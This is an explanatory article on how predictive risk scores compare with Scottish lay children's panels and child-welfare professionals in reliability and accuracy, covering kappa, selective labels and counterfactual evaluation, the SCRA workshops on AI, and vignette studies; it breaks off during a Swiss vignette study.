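# AI risk scores compared with lay panels and professionals in child-welfare decisions

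## The decisions compared and the measures of reliability

Child-welfare agencies, also called Child Protective Services in the United States, receive reports that a child may be at risk of abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. If an investigation raises serious concerns, an agency, a court or a tribunal decides whether the child can stay at home and on what terms. Social workers and judges make most of these decisions. Some places give some of them to a lay panel, a group of trained members of the public who are not child-welfare professionals but whose decision is binding. Some agencies now also show their staff a risk score, which is a number computed from recorded data that ranks children or families by the estimated chance of a specified later event. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used one at its hotline since August 2016.

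The AI behind these scores is often fairly simple. A predictive risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that turns administrative records, such as earlier reports to the agency, into a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes one from a Colorado county that uses a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and shows the worker a number from 1 to 20.

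Whether such a number is more reliable than a person depends on the decision in question and on what "reliable" means.

### Who decides what

A report to an agency is called a referral. The agency can screen it in, sending it for investigation, or screen it out, closing it without one. US agencies received 4.365 million referrals in federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, according to a summary of the federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). One referral can concern several children. The 4.399 million referrals of 2023 covered about 7.8 million children, according to Better Care Network's *Child Maltreatment 2023*, so an error rate per referral differs from an error rate per child.

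Practice at this stage varies by county. In Allegheny County, the person who takes the call gathers background and consults a supervisor. In the Colorado county, a team of about five social workers meets each weekday morning, has only minutes for each family, and screens in roughly 30% of referrals. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) point out in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that staff often decide without visiting or speaking to the family.

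Removal comes later and is based on much more information. An investigator visits the home, talks to the people involved, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. The investigator may then recommend services or, in extreme cases, remove the child to foster care. A judge must usually approve the removal, beforehand or soon after.

The last decision is whether to order compulsory measures, which are legal requirements the family cannot refuse, such as supervision at home or a rule about where the child lives. In most countries a judge decides this, but in Scotland a tribunal of three lay panel members, called a children's hearing, does.

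A mistaken screen-in subjects a family to an intrusive visit, while a mistaken removal takes a child from their home, at least for a time. The evidence also differs, since the hotline worker has a phone call and a file while the panel has reports and the family in the room. Results for one decision therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another. Chouldechova and her co-authors, who helped to build the Allegheny models, say that models suited to the hotline may be inadequate for deciding which families should get services.

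### Consistency

Consistency is the degree to which different decision-makers, or the same one on different days, reach the same decision on the same case. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two people agree, but it overstates their consistency. If two reviewers each seldom recommend removal, they will agree on most cases even if they choose which children to remove at random.

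Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two reviewers would reach if their decisions were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 files. Each recommends removal in 20 of them, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would say "remove" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "leave at home" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. It is much lower than the raw agreement of 80% because the reviewers agree on few removals. They disagree on 20 files, ten in each direction, so both recommend removal in only ten. Each reviewer would leave at home half of the 20 children the other would remove.

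Kappa can be very low despite high raw agreement when nearly all cases fall into one category. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) attributes this to outcomes that are very common or to raters who strongly favour one answer. If two reviewers each recommend removal in 5 files out of 100 and never pick the same child, they agree on 90% of files, but kappa is about −0.05. That low value is fair because they never agree on which child to remove. A low value can be unfair when two reviewers give the same answer nearly every time because they both correctly see that nearly every case calls for it, since kappa does not account for their shared expertise. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) raises this objection and adds that kappa's model of chance, in which raters always guess, does not describe how people rate. A kappa is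 therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each reviewer recommends action.

These measures of reliability don't show whether decisions are right. Two screeners who both screen in every referral from a doctor and screen out everything else would have a kappa of 1, but if the children who go on to suffer harm all came to notice through schools and neighbours, both screeners would miss every one of them. Similarly, a predictive risk model produces the same score each time it is given the same data, even if its formula is useless. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Ground(less) Truth* using terms from measurement theory. Reliability corresponds roughly to low statistical variance and validity to low statistical bias, and a measure can have one without the other.

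Inconsistency between reviewers limits their average accuracy. When two reviewers give opposite answers on a file, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20 files out of 100, they make at least 20 errors between them, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Researchers can calculate this minimum without knowing what happened to the children.

### Accuracy, and a thousand referrals

Accuracy is how closely decisions or scores match a stated later outcome. In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 referrals, each about one child, and 50 of the children later suffer harm. Assume for now that the harm is visible to everyone and that an investigation would not have changed it.

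The workers pick 300 of the 1,000 referrals to investigate, and their list includes 25 of the 50 harmed children. A predictive risk model scores the same referrals, and the 300 with the highest scores include 35 of the harmed children. The two lists share 140 referrals, 20 for harmed children and 120 for unharmed ones.

*Sensitivity* is the share of the harmed children who are on the list. The workers' list includes 25 of the 50, or 50%, and the score's list includes 35, or 70%. The harmed children left off are false negatives, 25 for the workers and 15 for the score.

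The *false-positive rate* is the share of unharmed children who are on the list. The workers' list of 300 includes 275 of the 950 unharmed children, or 29%. The score's list of 300 includes 265, or 28%.

*Precision* is the share of children on the list who turn out to be harmed. It is 8.3% for the workers and 11.7% for the score. Both figures are low, as they would be for almost any method, because harm is rare in this population. A list of 300 children chosen at random would have a precision of about 5%.

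Because the outcome is rare, the most natural measure, the percentage of correct decisions, is also misleading. The workers are correct on 70% of the referrals and the score on 72%. An agency that screened out every referral would protect no children but would be correct on 95%.

Sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision all depend on the cut-off score the agency chooses, while the AUC (area under the curve) describes the whole ranking. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 50 harmed and 950 unharmed children, there are 47,500 possible pairs of one harmed and one unharmed child, and an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the harmed child has the higher score in 38,000 of them. However, the AUC gives weight to cut-offs that no agency would use, and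 it does not show how many of the flagged families would be investigated unnecessarily.

AUC also makes comparisons with people uneven, because a worker who says only yes or no produces many ties. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, the workers in the example have an AUC of about 0.61. The score has an AUC of about 0.71 when it is reduced to a yes or no at 300, and the AUC of its full ranking would probably be higher. Part of any gap between a score's published AUC and a worker's may therefore come from the score's finer scale.

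It is tempting to expect that workers and score together must beat either alone, because each finds children whom the other misses. The obvious ways to combine the lists give these results:

| Who gets an investigation | Investigations | Harmed children found | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' list | 300 | 25 | 50% | 29% | 8.3% |
| 300 highest scores | 300 | 35 | 70% | 28% | 11.7% |
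| On either list | 460 | 40 | 80% | 44% | 8.7% |
| On both lists | 140 | 20 | 40% | 13% | 14.3% |

Investigating everyone on either list finds the most harmed children, and investigating only those on both lists gives the best precision, but neither result shows that combining the lists helps. The "either" rule requires 160 more investigations than the score's list and finds five more children, or 32 extra investigations per additional child. An agency might consider that well worthwhile, but it could instead investigate the 160 referrals with the next-highest scores. The 700 referrals outside the score's top 300 include 15 harmed children, so 160 chosen at random would include three or four of them on average. The 160 with the next-highest scores would need to include only five to match the "either" rule.

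By the same test, the "both" rule has to identify more harmed children than the 140 highest scores do. If the 35 harmed children were spread evenly through the score's top 300, the highest 140 would include about 16 of them, fewer than the 20 identified by the "both" rule. But harm is usually concentrated at the top of a useful ranking, so the score alone might identify as many or more.

So a combination is better only if it finds more harmed children than the better single decider does with the same number of investigations. With 300 investigations, the better single decider finds 35. If a worker who has seen the score keeps the 140 referrals on which the lists agree, she has 160 investigations left for the 320 referrals on which they disagree, which include 20 harmed children. Following the score on all of these finds 15 of the 20. To improve on that, she has to find at least 16, which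 requires knowing when to override the score. Disagreeing with it does not in itself show skill. In this example the workers and the score agree on 68% of referrals, a kappa of about 0.24, and kappa would be the same if the workers were the better judges.

### What stands in for harm

Agencies have no complete list of maltreated children. Many incidents never come to official notice, and children often recall them poorly or selectively, as Grimon and Mills note. Researchers therefore use a proxy outcome, a recorded event that they measure instead of maltreatment itself.

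The Allegheny and Colorado tools both predict whether a child will go into foster care within two years. Chouldechova and colleagues chose this event in Allegheny partly because it is directly observable and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. They also chose it because hotline staff do not decide on placements, so staff who see a high score are less likely to bring about the placement it predicts.

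Placement is a decision by other officials, so a model that predicted it perfectly would reproduce the judgement of investigators and courts, mistakes included. Chouldechova and her co-authors propose an "oracle test", a thought experiment in which one imagines a flawless predictor of placement and asks which worries remain. Even with such a predictor, if reporting and investigation differ by race, placement may track maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others. An investigation that counts as a false positive because the child stayed at home may still have been justified on other grounds. A child whose report was screened out may also suffer harm that no agency discovers, and the case then goes into the data as a correct screen-out.

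Other proxies have other weaknesses. A new referral may only reflect a watchful neighbour. Substantiation, an investigator's finding that the allegation is true, is also an official's opinion. Hospital records have the great advantage of not depending on the agency's decisions, but they omit any harm that never brings a child to hospital. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and then testing it against several others. This is a sensible check, but agreement among proxies from the same agency is weaker evidence than agreement with an outside source. An error rate means little unless the outcome is named, because 70% sensitivity for foster placement is a different finding from 70% sensitivity for hospital injuries.

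### Outcomes that nobody records

Even a good proxy may exist for only some of the children, because human decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant.

In child-welfare hotline data, the missing outcomes are mostly those of referrals that workers screened out, because placement normally follows an investigation. Allegheny's data for April 2010 to July 2014 held 76,964 records, one for each child on each referral, but Chouldechova and her co-authors could train and test their models only on the 46,503 from screened-in referrals. Such a model estimates the chance of placement among children whom a worker has already judged to need an investigation. In the notation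 of De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, this is P(Y | X, D = 1) rather than P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X the recorded data and D = 1 the human decision to act. The hotline worker needs P(Y | X), because she has not yet decided whether to screen the referral in.

The invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that harm comes to light only if the workers investigate. The data then cover 300 referrals and 25 harmed children, 20 of whom are also on the score's list. The score's sensitivity appears to be 80% when it is really 70%, and its false-positive rate appears to be 44% (120 of 275) when it is really 28%. The workers' sensitivity appears to be 100%, because the data include only the harmed children they chose to investigate. The data also leave out the 15 harmed children whom the score would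 have added, who are the whole reason for using it.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same one-sided evidence at a company that was exploring machine learning for its decisions on microloans, which are very small loans. D'Amour, who advised the company, could check the software against repayments where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it would have approved a loan that they refused, because that loan was never made. Similarly, researchers studying a hotline can check the referrals that a score would have closed and workers investigated, but not those that workers closed and the score would have sent for investigation.

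There are partial remedies. Some screened-out children are later referred again and investigated, and the Allegheny team reported from preliminary work that its models continued to perform well on those who were referred again soon. However, children who are referred again are not typical of all those whose cases were closed. Bail researchers compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases more or less at random, but this is difficult at a hotline, where staff sit together and decide cases jointly. A worker may also have heard something on the phone that is not recorded in any database. Under these conditions, and without further assumptions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible values for how an algorithm compares with human decisions.

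Decisions about removal and compulsory measures can be checked against later harm at home only for children who stay there. If a panel leaves a child at home and the child is hurt, the mistake may become public, but no later event shows that a removed child would have been safe.

### Harm that an investigation prevents

The example has so far assumed that investigations don't change outcomes, but agencies investigate to prevent harm. Suppose that ten of the 25 children on the workers' list who would have been harmed are spared because someone visited and the family got help. The records will then show 40 harmed children instead of 50, and the ten correct choices will count as false positives. The workers' sensitivity drops from 50% to 37.5% and their precision from 8.3% to 5%, so preventing harm makes their choices look less accurate. A model trained on these records would also give low scores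 to children like those ten, because the records show them as unharmed.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) aim to correct for this in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. The usual model estimates the risk of a bad outcome given whatever the agency did at the time, but the screener needs to know the risk if she closes the referral. They call this second risk counterfactual because nobody can observe it for families the agency investigated.

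Their solution has two parts. They train a model only on screened-out referrals, which gives an estimate, s₀, of the risk without an investigation. Then, to judge any model fairly across all referrals, they estimate for each one the outcome that would have followed a screen-out:

estimated outcome = s₀ + [(1 − T) / (1 − π)] × (Y − s₀)

T is 1 if the agency screened the referral in and 0 if not, Y is what actually happened, and π is the estimated chance that the agency would screen in a referral with those features. For a screened-in referral, the second term is zero, leaving only s₀. For a screened-out referral, the formula adds the difference between the actual outcome and the estimate, with more weight the less likely the agency was to screen it out. If π is 0.75, the weight is four, because the referral represents itself and three similar ones that the agency investigated. Sensitivity,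 precision and the false-positive rate then follow from these estimates. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it can tolerate a faulty model of either the outcome or the agency's decisions, but not both.

Coston and her co-authors first tested this on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the true outcomes. Without intervention, 40% would have had the bad outcome, but intervention reduced this to 17%. The ordinary evaluation rated the ordinary model above the alternative, although the alternative was actually better. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the models' true performance.

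They then found the same reversal in more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with a new referral within six months as the outcome. Because there was no known truth to check against this time, they tested how well the models, which were trained on new referrals, ranked investigated children by their risk of placement. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had 0.62. If the agency had screened in the half of calls that the ordinary model rated riskier, it would have closed nearly 50% of the cases that ended in placement, compared with 27% using the counterfactual model.

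This large difference shows that the standard way of testing these tools can lead to choosing the wrong one. But the method assumes that the records contain everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, which nobody can test. Coston and her co-authors think this may be a reasonable assumption here because their data included the type of allegation and the workers' own risk ratings. The placement check treats the agency's later decisions as correct, so it does little to settle whether workers or scores are more accurate. The researchers also had to use new referrals as the outcome because placement data are missing for closed cases, although the county's own review had found that the risk of a new referral was a poor guide to whether a case needs investigating.

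An experiment avoids some of these assumptions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) consider a trial that randomizes, case by case, whether the human sees the computer's recommendation. On average, random assignment gives each group the same number of children who would suffer harm without an investigation. Suppose each group has 1,000 referrals and 300 investigations, and hospital records later show 25 harmed children among those screened out without the score and 15 among those screened out with it. The workers with the score missed ten fewer children. Since they investigated the same number of families, they must also have made ten fewer unnecessary investigations, although the total number of unnecessary investigations in each group remains unknown. This inference requires an outcome that can be observed in screened-out cases and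 a score that affects families only through the worker's decision.

The same trial gives only upper and lower limits on the error rate of a score acting alone, because the score did not decide any family's case by itself. Those limits can still be narrow enough to be useful. Ben-Michael and his co-authors ran such a trial on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, with failure to appear in court and new crimes as the outcomes. The recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. For failure to appear and new violent crime, following the recommendations automatically would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made.

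## Scotland's lay panels in children's hearings

In Scotland, three volunteers decide whether a child needs compulsory measures. Unlike the judge in the Dane County trial, who was a trained lawyer, they need no background in law or social work. They come from the Children's Panel, a national body that is the largest legal tribunal in Scotland, according to the Scottish Government's consultation paper *Children's hearings redesign*. The hearings deal with both children who may need protection and children who have broken the law.

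### From referral to order

A case begins with a referral to a children's reporter, an official who decides whether a child should go before a hearing. Reporters work for the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration (SCRA) and receive referrals from the police, schools, health staff and social workers. The reporter's decision is more like an American hotline worker's than the panel's is. The panel sees only the children whom reporters send to a hearing.

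If the reporter arranges a hearing, the family receives a statement of grounds, which sets out the legal reasons for the hearing and the facts behind them. If the family accepts the grounds, the panel can consider an order. If the family disputes them, the panel must either drop the case or have it sent to a sheriff, a local judge, who decides whether the grounds are true. Panel members therefore decide what should happen next, largely by forecasting how the child will fare at home or somewhere else, and do not usually have to work out whether an assault took place or who committed it.

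The three panel members read the professionals' reports beforehand, then talk with the child, the parents and the social worker in the same room. At the end, each member in turn states a decision and the reasons for it, normally without a break to confer. A decision needs two of the three votes. The written record, which includes any dissent, follows within five working days. The main order the panel can make is a compulsory supervision order, which can specify where the child lives and whom the child sees.

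In principle, three members should be more reliable than one. Suppose that each member, deciding independently, would be right in 70% of cases, however one defines "right". The majority is right when all three members are, or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three panel members are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority decision is right in about 78% of cases. Voting also improves consistency. If every member has a 70% chance of favouring removal in a particular case, two members deciding alone would agree 58% of the time, while two separate panels would agree 66% of the time.

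Real panel members are not independent, though. All three read the same reports, so an omission in a report can mislead all of them, and the second and third to speak have already heard a colleague's decision. If the other two always followed the first speaker, the panel would be right only as often as that one person, 70% of the time. In *A qualitative study of decision-making by children's panel members in Scotland* (Pizzey-Gray, Stack and Puckering, 2018), one panel member recalled a case from her early days in which she "got swept up" by a colleague's strong opinions, and which ended in a majority decision that she regretted.

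Voting can make a panel less accurate than its individual members. If three members judge independently and each is right only 40% of the time on a type of case, perhaps because the warning signs are misleading, the majority would be right only 35% of the time.

Recorded dissents could roughly measure how often panel members disagree after reading the same papers and meeting the same family. They would probably understate the disagreement, since a doubtful member may go along with the others.

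### What panel members go by

Pizzey-Gray and her co-authors gave six panel members, aged 50 to 67 and all from one area, a written case in two parts. The members thought aloud about the case and then answered questions about how they decide. All six considered face-to-face observation essential. One described watching whom a child goes to, how the child looks at the parents and whether people make eye contact.

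Panel members also looked for evidence that a parent had changed and could sustain the change. They considered whether the parent was working with professionals or only appearing to, and what help the grandparents or local services could give. One member, who had worked in health, said she always emphasised the health side of a case. If other members do the same with their own backgrounds, the outcome for a family could depend partly on which members hear its case.

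*Communication and complexity* (Duncan, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, draws mainly on direct observation of 67 children's hearings and pre-hearing panels, which are shorter meetings about procedure. Duncan also interviewed 20 panel members. In her account, members first form a view from the papers and then explore it with the family at the hearing. Written reports were crucial to their preparation. Emotion was central to the hearing, where members had to manage other people's feelings as well as their own. Their skill with language affected how well they heard and considered the child's views.

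If panels lean this heavily on written reports, their accuracy depends partly on the accuracy of those reports. A volunteer who reads a social-work report picks up the professional's knowledge of the family, along with any mistakes in the report. Lay panels and professionals are therefore not fully independent sources of judgement to compare.

Panel members can observe things at a hearing that a risk score computed from past records cannot reflect, such as how a toddler responds to her mother that morning. These observations could justify departing from a score, but they could also mislead members. A parent may avoid eye contact out of fear of losing a child, and a practised parent may come across well. Neither study tested whether members' impressions at the hearing predict how a child later fares.

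In SCRA's *A Double-edged Sword* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in the hearings system, a social worker recalled seeing "one very strong character or one very upset parent" shift the direction of a hearing. The social worker also mentioned lack of sleep as an influence on decisions. This is one professional's recollection, but it describes a kind of inconsistency that a computed score does not have.

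To measure that inconsistency, researchers would need to give the same case to many panels and count their decisions. Pizzey-Gray and her co-authors gave a single case to six panel members, but they reported the themes in the members' reasoning, not how many would have removed the child, and six answers would be too few to calculate a useful kappa. They also did not give the case to any professionals. A larger study could give the case, which they had adapted from Dutch research on assessing parents, to both volunteers and social workers to see whether the two groups agree.

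### Why appeals do not give an error rate

A child, a parent or a safeguarder (a person appointed to protect the child's interests in the case) can appeal to a sheriff against a panel's decision. Under the Children's Hearings (Scotland) Act 2011, the sheriff must confirm the decision if satisfied that it is justified. Otherwise the sheriff can change or end the order, or send the case to another hearing.

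An appeal against a panel's decision succeeds if a sheriff concludes that the decision was not justified. Suppose panels make 1,000 decisions in a year, families appeal against 40 of them, and 16 appeals succeed. That is 40% of appeals and 1.6% of decisions, but neither figure measures how often the panels were wrong about a child. A sheriff might find a decision unjustified because the panel gave inadequate reasons or treated a parent unfairly, even if the order was the best one for the child. A decision can also be fully justified on the evidence available and still be followed by an injury six months later.

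Appeals also come disproportionately from parents contesting a removal, since they have little reason to challenge a decision to leave the child with them. A young child wrongly left in danger is unlikely to appeal, so unless a safeguarder intervenes, the mistake does not appear in the figures. This is another form of the selective-labels problem, because here the family's choice to appeal determines which decisions are re-examined.

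Changes in appeals over time are also hard to interpret. The Scottish Government says hearings have become more contentious and litigious, and the involvement of more lawyers could increase appeals even if the panels' judgement had not declined.

How often panels depart from social workers' recommendations would have a similar weakness as a measure of their accuracy. Frequent departures might mean that a panel was correcting the social workers' mistakes or adding its own. If a panel always followed the recommendations, it would have the same error rate as the social workers.

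Measuring accuracy would require following children after their hearings, for instance through hospital records. Duncan's observations and interviews could not provide this information, and neither could a written case about an invented family. Accuracy would be hard to measure even with a follow-up study, because the panel's order changes what happens to the child.

Researchers could get around this by comparing strict and lenient members, as bail researchers do with judges, provided that rotas assign members without regard to the case. But each volunteer decides few cases. Members sit for about two sessions a month on average, with up to three cases in each, or at most about 72 cases a year. A member who favours removal in 30% of cases in the long run could, by chance, favour it in anywhere from about 19% to 41% of cases in a year of 72 cases. Researchers would therefore need several years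 of records to tell a strict member from a lenient one.

The small numbers also make it hard for members to learn from experience. A hearing may ask for one of its members to sit again at the child's next hearing, but the rules require this only where practicable, so a volunteer who sends a child home may never find out how the child got on.

### What people in the system think of a risk score

SCRA's study examined whether people would accept AI in the system at all. SCRA was already exploring one tool to help remove sensitive information from reports and another to help reporters prepare witness statements. Its researchers held 29 workshops with 163 people: 19 young people, 21 parents and carers, and 123 others whom they classed as professionals. This group included 23 panel members, although panel members are volunteers.

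The researchers presented several fictional scenarios, including one about a risk score for child sexual exploitation. In this form of abuse, which professionals often fail to recognise, someone gives a young person gifts, drugs, money or affection in exchange for sexual activity. For every young person referred to the system in the scenario, software searches their files for words and phrases that suggest exploitation, drawing on existing tools for identifying young people at risk. It gives the reporter a score, which they can change, and links to the passages behind it.

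The score in this scenario goes to reporters, not panels, so it would influence which children get attention at referral but would not directly affect whether a panel orders a removal. Its design seems closer to a scoring form that software fills in from the file than to a predictive risk model with weights estimated from outcomes. Nobody had built it, so it had no error rate. The workshops gathered opinions about the idea and could not show whether reporters using such a score would identify more exploited children.

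Several participants saw a case for using a risk score. One parent said that panels "can make wrong decisions as well" and thought it might be better to use both, although human error alone does not show that adding a score would reduce it. An advocacy worker, whose job is to help children and families express their views, thought a score could ensure that two children facing the same risks received the same rating even when different people handled their cases. Another suggested that in a small community a professional might know a family too well to suspect exploitation, but a computer would not have that problem. SCRA also listed the uses of AI that participants had proposed themselves. The most frequent, proposed seven times, was a tool to help identify risk alongside professional judgement. The proposals came from staff, lawyers, social workers and advocacy groups, and none came from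 the young people.

Others doubted the material such a score would use. A staff member at Children's Hearings Scotland, the body that supports panel members, said that an experienced reader can notice when something is missing from a report, while software that looks for trigger words cannot. Some participants expected report writers to learn which words raise a score and use them to move a family up the list. If that happened, two children in the same danger could get different scores because their social workers wrote differently.

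When SCRA tested transcription software, it found that the software made more mistakes with working-class or Glaswegian voices. These errors could enter a child's file before anyone calculates a risk score from it.

Participants also disagreed about how people would respond to a score. Some feared that staff, especially if overworked, would trust it too much because it appears neutral. A social worker instead predicted that people who had already made up their minds would cite the score as fact when it supported them and dismiss it as just a computer when it did not. If staff trust the score too much, they will repeat its errors. Selective use will leave their decisions much the same but make them more confident in those decisions.

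Another social worker worried about blame, and imagined a reporter who receives a high score, speaks to everyone involved and concludes that the software is wrong. The reporter would still wonder whether it might have been right, and whether a disciplinary hearing a year or two later would ask why anyone had overruled it. If a reporter overrides a high score and the child turns out to be a victim, the false negative can be traced to that reporter. Following a high score that was wrong puts the family through an unnecessary process, but few people will ever identify it as a mistake. Reporters under that pressure would tend to override low scores more readily than high ones, which would reduce false negatives but increase false positives. An agency might want that trade-off, but it ought to choose it openly rather than let staff anxiety produce it.

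A member of SCRA's staff proposed that reporters reach their own decision before seeing the score, to limit its influence. A young person suggested much the same, arguing that someone who sees the score first will look for reasons to support it. Although the participants did not mention it, recording reporters' decisions before and after they see the score would also let researchers compare both with later events and find out whether the changes were improvements. Without the first record, no one can tell whether a reporter independently agreed with the score or deferred to it.

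Deciding before seeing the score takes as long as working without one, and a reporter who has committed to a decision may be reluctant to change it even when the score is right.

The young people were, overall, against involving AI in decisions that affect children and families. Many adults regarded AI in the hearings system as inevitable, often with some resignation, but the young people did not. One called it "a way of creating shortcuts" where there should be none, and others wanted the money spent on direct support. A small minority would accept AI for basic administration. Only eight of the 19 said they had attended a hearing, but the system makes decisions about people their age. A more accurate score would not necessarily resolve their objection, which was not only about accuracy.

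SCRA's researchers recommended that AI tools should not make decisions or replace human interaction, and that the system should use them only where necessary. This clearly excludes a computer that orders supervision or removal. It is less clear whether it excludes a score that a reporter can read and overrule, since the reporter would still decide. SCRA plans to keep exploring AI tools and to draw up a policy for them with Saidot, an AI governance company.

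Only nine social workers took part in the workshops, and all the parents came from Scotland's central belt, so the workshops were not a representative survey. Most participants learned about the technology during the session. Their comments are most useful as predictions about how people would behave when a risk score is used, which trials can test.

### Paid and specialist members

Scotland is changing its panels. *Hearings for Children*, an earlier review of the system, recommended a full-time salaried chair and two paid members for every hearing. Ministers rejected that structure because of its cost and the number of staff it would need. But the Scottish Government accepted that cases had become more complex, and that relying entirely on unpaid lay members might be asking too much of them.

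The Scottish Parliament unanimously passed a more limited reform on 19 March 2026, according to Children in Scotland's *Statement on the Children (Care, Care Experience, Service Planning) (Scotland) Bill* (2026). SCRA's *Children (Care, Care Experience and Services Planning) Act receives Royal Assent* (2026) reports that the bill had received Royal Assent, the final step in becoming law, by 19 May.

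Under the *Children (Care, Care Experience and Services Planning) (Scotland) Act 2026*, the panel will have ordinary members and chairing members, and the National Convener, the official who appoints them, may add specialists. A chairing member will be able to handle some hearings alone. A grounds hearing deciding whether to make a compulsory supervision order must still have three members, so the most serious decisions about new cases will keep any protection a majority vote gives.

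It is a little less clear which panel members can be paid. UNISON Scotland's *Briefing 160 Children Care Bill 2025* (2025) described the original bill as allowing payment only for chairing and specialist members, and only in defined circumstances. The Act's section on pay, *Remuneration of Children's Panel members*, allows it for "panel members" without specifying which, while SCRA's summary of the changes mentions only chairs. Neither the pay section nor the one on single-member hearings came into force at Royal Assent.

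The reform will require the National Convener, when choosing a chair, to consider the benefit of having the same person chair all of a child's hearings. Keeping the same chair should make successive decisions about that child more consistent and let the chair see how earlier decisions turned out, which volunteers often do not. But a chair who misjudges a family at the first hearing may carry that view into the next. The Scottish Government had warned that too much continuity could undermine members' objectivity.

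Adding specialist members would make some panels more like Norway's, in which a legally qualified chair normally sits with an expert and a lay member. The members of a Norwegian panel decide jointly, so one cannot tell from their decisions whether the expert or the lay member made the panel more accurate. The Scottish Government suggested that specialists might be people qualified in child development or with professional experience of working with children. Whether they would make panels more accurate depends on how well such professionals judge these cases themselves.

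## Professionals' agreement and error rates

Researchers have used two main methods to test how well professionals judge these cases. Some give many professionals the same written case, called a vignette, and compare the answers to measure consistency. Others study agencies that assign families to investigators in rotation, so that each family gets its investigator by chance. These studies come closer to measuring accuracy, because agency records show what later happened to the children who stayed at home.

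### One written case, 828 professionals

For *Decision making in child protection* (2015), Benbenishty, Davidson-Arad and colleagues gave the same three-page case to 828 practitioners in Israel, the Netherlands, Northern Ireland and Spain. The case concerns Dana, a seven-year-old whose teacher reports worrying marks and earlier injuries. Dana is quiet, has unexplained outbursts of rage and will not answer the school psychologist's questions. Her father is unemployed and the family has little support. The practitioners chose among six responses, from no further intervention to foster care without the parents' consent.

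Of the 816 who answered, 37% would have removed Dana, with or without consent. The share varied widely by country. The last two columns below, calculated from the published answers, give the chance that two practitioners picked at random from the same row would agree.

| Practitioners | Would remove Dana | Two agree on whether to remove | Two choose the same response of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
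| Israel | 25.5% | 62% | 47% |
| Netherlands | 31.3% | 57% | 39% |
| Northern Ireland | 39.1% | 52% | 45% |
| Spain | 53.0% | 50% | 26% |
| All four countries | 37.0% | 53% | 35% |

Two Spanish practitioners would agree about removing Dana about half the time. Kappa cannot be calculated from a single case, but the answers do give a minimum error rate. If there is one right answer for Dana, at least 37% of the whole group got it wrong. The right answer might differ between countries, since a country with good foster homes and few family centres could reasonably remove more children, but that does not explain the split within Spain, where at least 47% must have been wrong.

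The practitioners agreed much more about the danger than about what to do. Their ratings of Dana's risk of emotional harm at home averaged between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 in every country, whatever their general views on removal. Israeli and Spanish practitioners did not differ significantly in their ratings of either physical or emotional risk, yet the Spanish were twice as likely to recommend removal. Their main disagreement was over how much danger justifies removing a child, which a risk score could not settle because it only estimates the danger.

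Personal attitudes accounted for part of the difference. Benbenishty and his co-authors also had the practitioners respond to 50 statements about child welfare, and used the answers to sort the practitioners into two groups, one strongly against removal and one more favourable to it. In the first group, 28% would have removed Dana, compared with 46% in the second. For removal without the parents' consent, the figures were 9% and 22%. The group against removal also rated the risk slightly lower, although both groups had read the same facts.

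Half the practitioners, chosen at random, read that Dana's mother would go to court to keep her, and the other half read that the mother was willing to try foster care. The two groups' recommendations did not differ significantly in any country. The researchers found this worrying because they think professionals should weigh a parent's wishes even when the parent has been neglectful.

The samples were not random. About half of the Israelis filled in the questionnaire at a conference, and many of the Spaniards were psychologists rather than social workers, so some of the gap between countries may be a gap between professions. Dana's case was also hard. Benbenishty and colleagues cite Lindsey (1992), among others, on the difficulty of these decisions, but point out that in some cases removal is clearly right or clearly unwarranted. Professionals would agree more often across an ordinary caseload,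 where most children are in no danger of removal.

Thresholds also change over time. After the death of a child whom several English agencies already knew, a parliamentary committee concluded that the threshold for taking children into care was too high. Applications for care orders rose by 50% in the last six months of 2008, and the danger to children in England is unlikely to have risen that much in the same period.

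### Measuring agreement over many cases

Gautschi (2022), in *(Dis)Agreement Among Professionals on Child Protection Assessments in Cases of Neglect*, tested whether professionals in German-speaking Switzerland could tell more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, which a study of disagreement over a single case cannot show. He wrote 54 versions of a case about a single mother suspected of neglecting her toddler, varying seven facts between them. Each of 543 professionals received three versions at random. They rated the risk on a seven-point scale and, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to recommend placement away from home. In all, they rated 1,625 vignettes, with 24 to 37 professionals judging each version.

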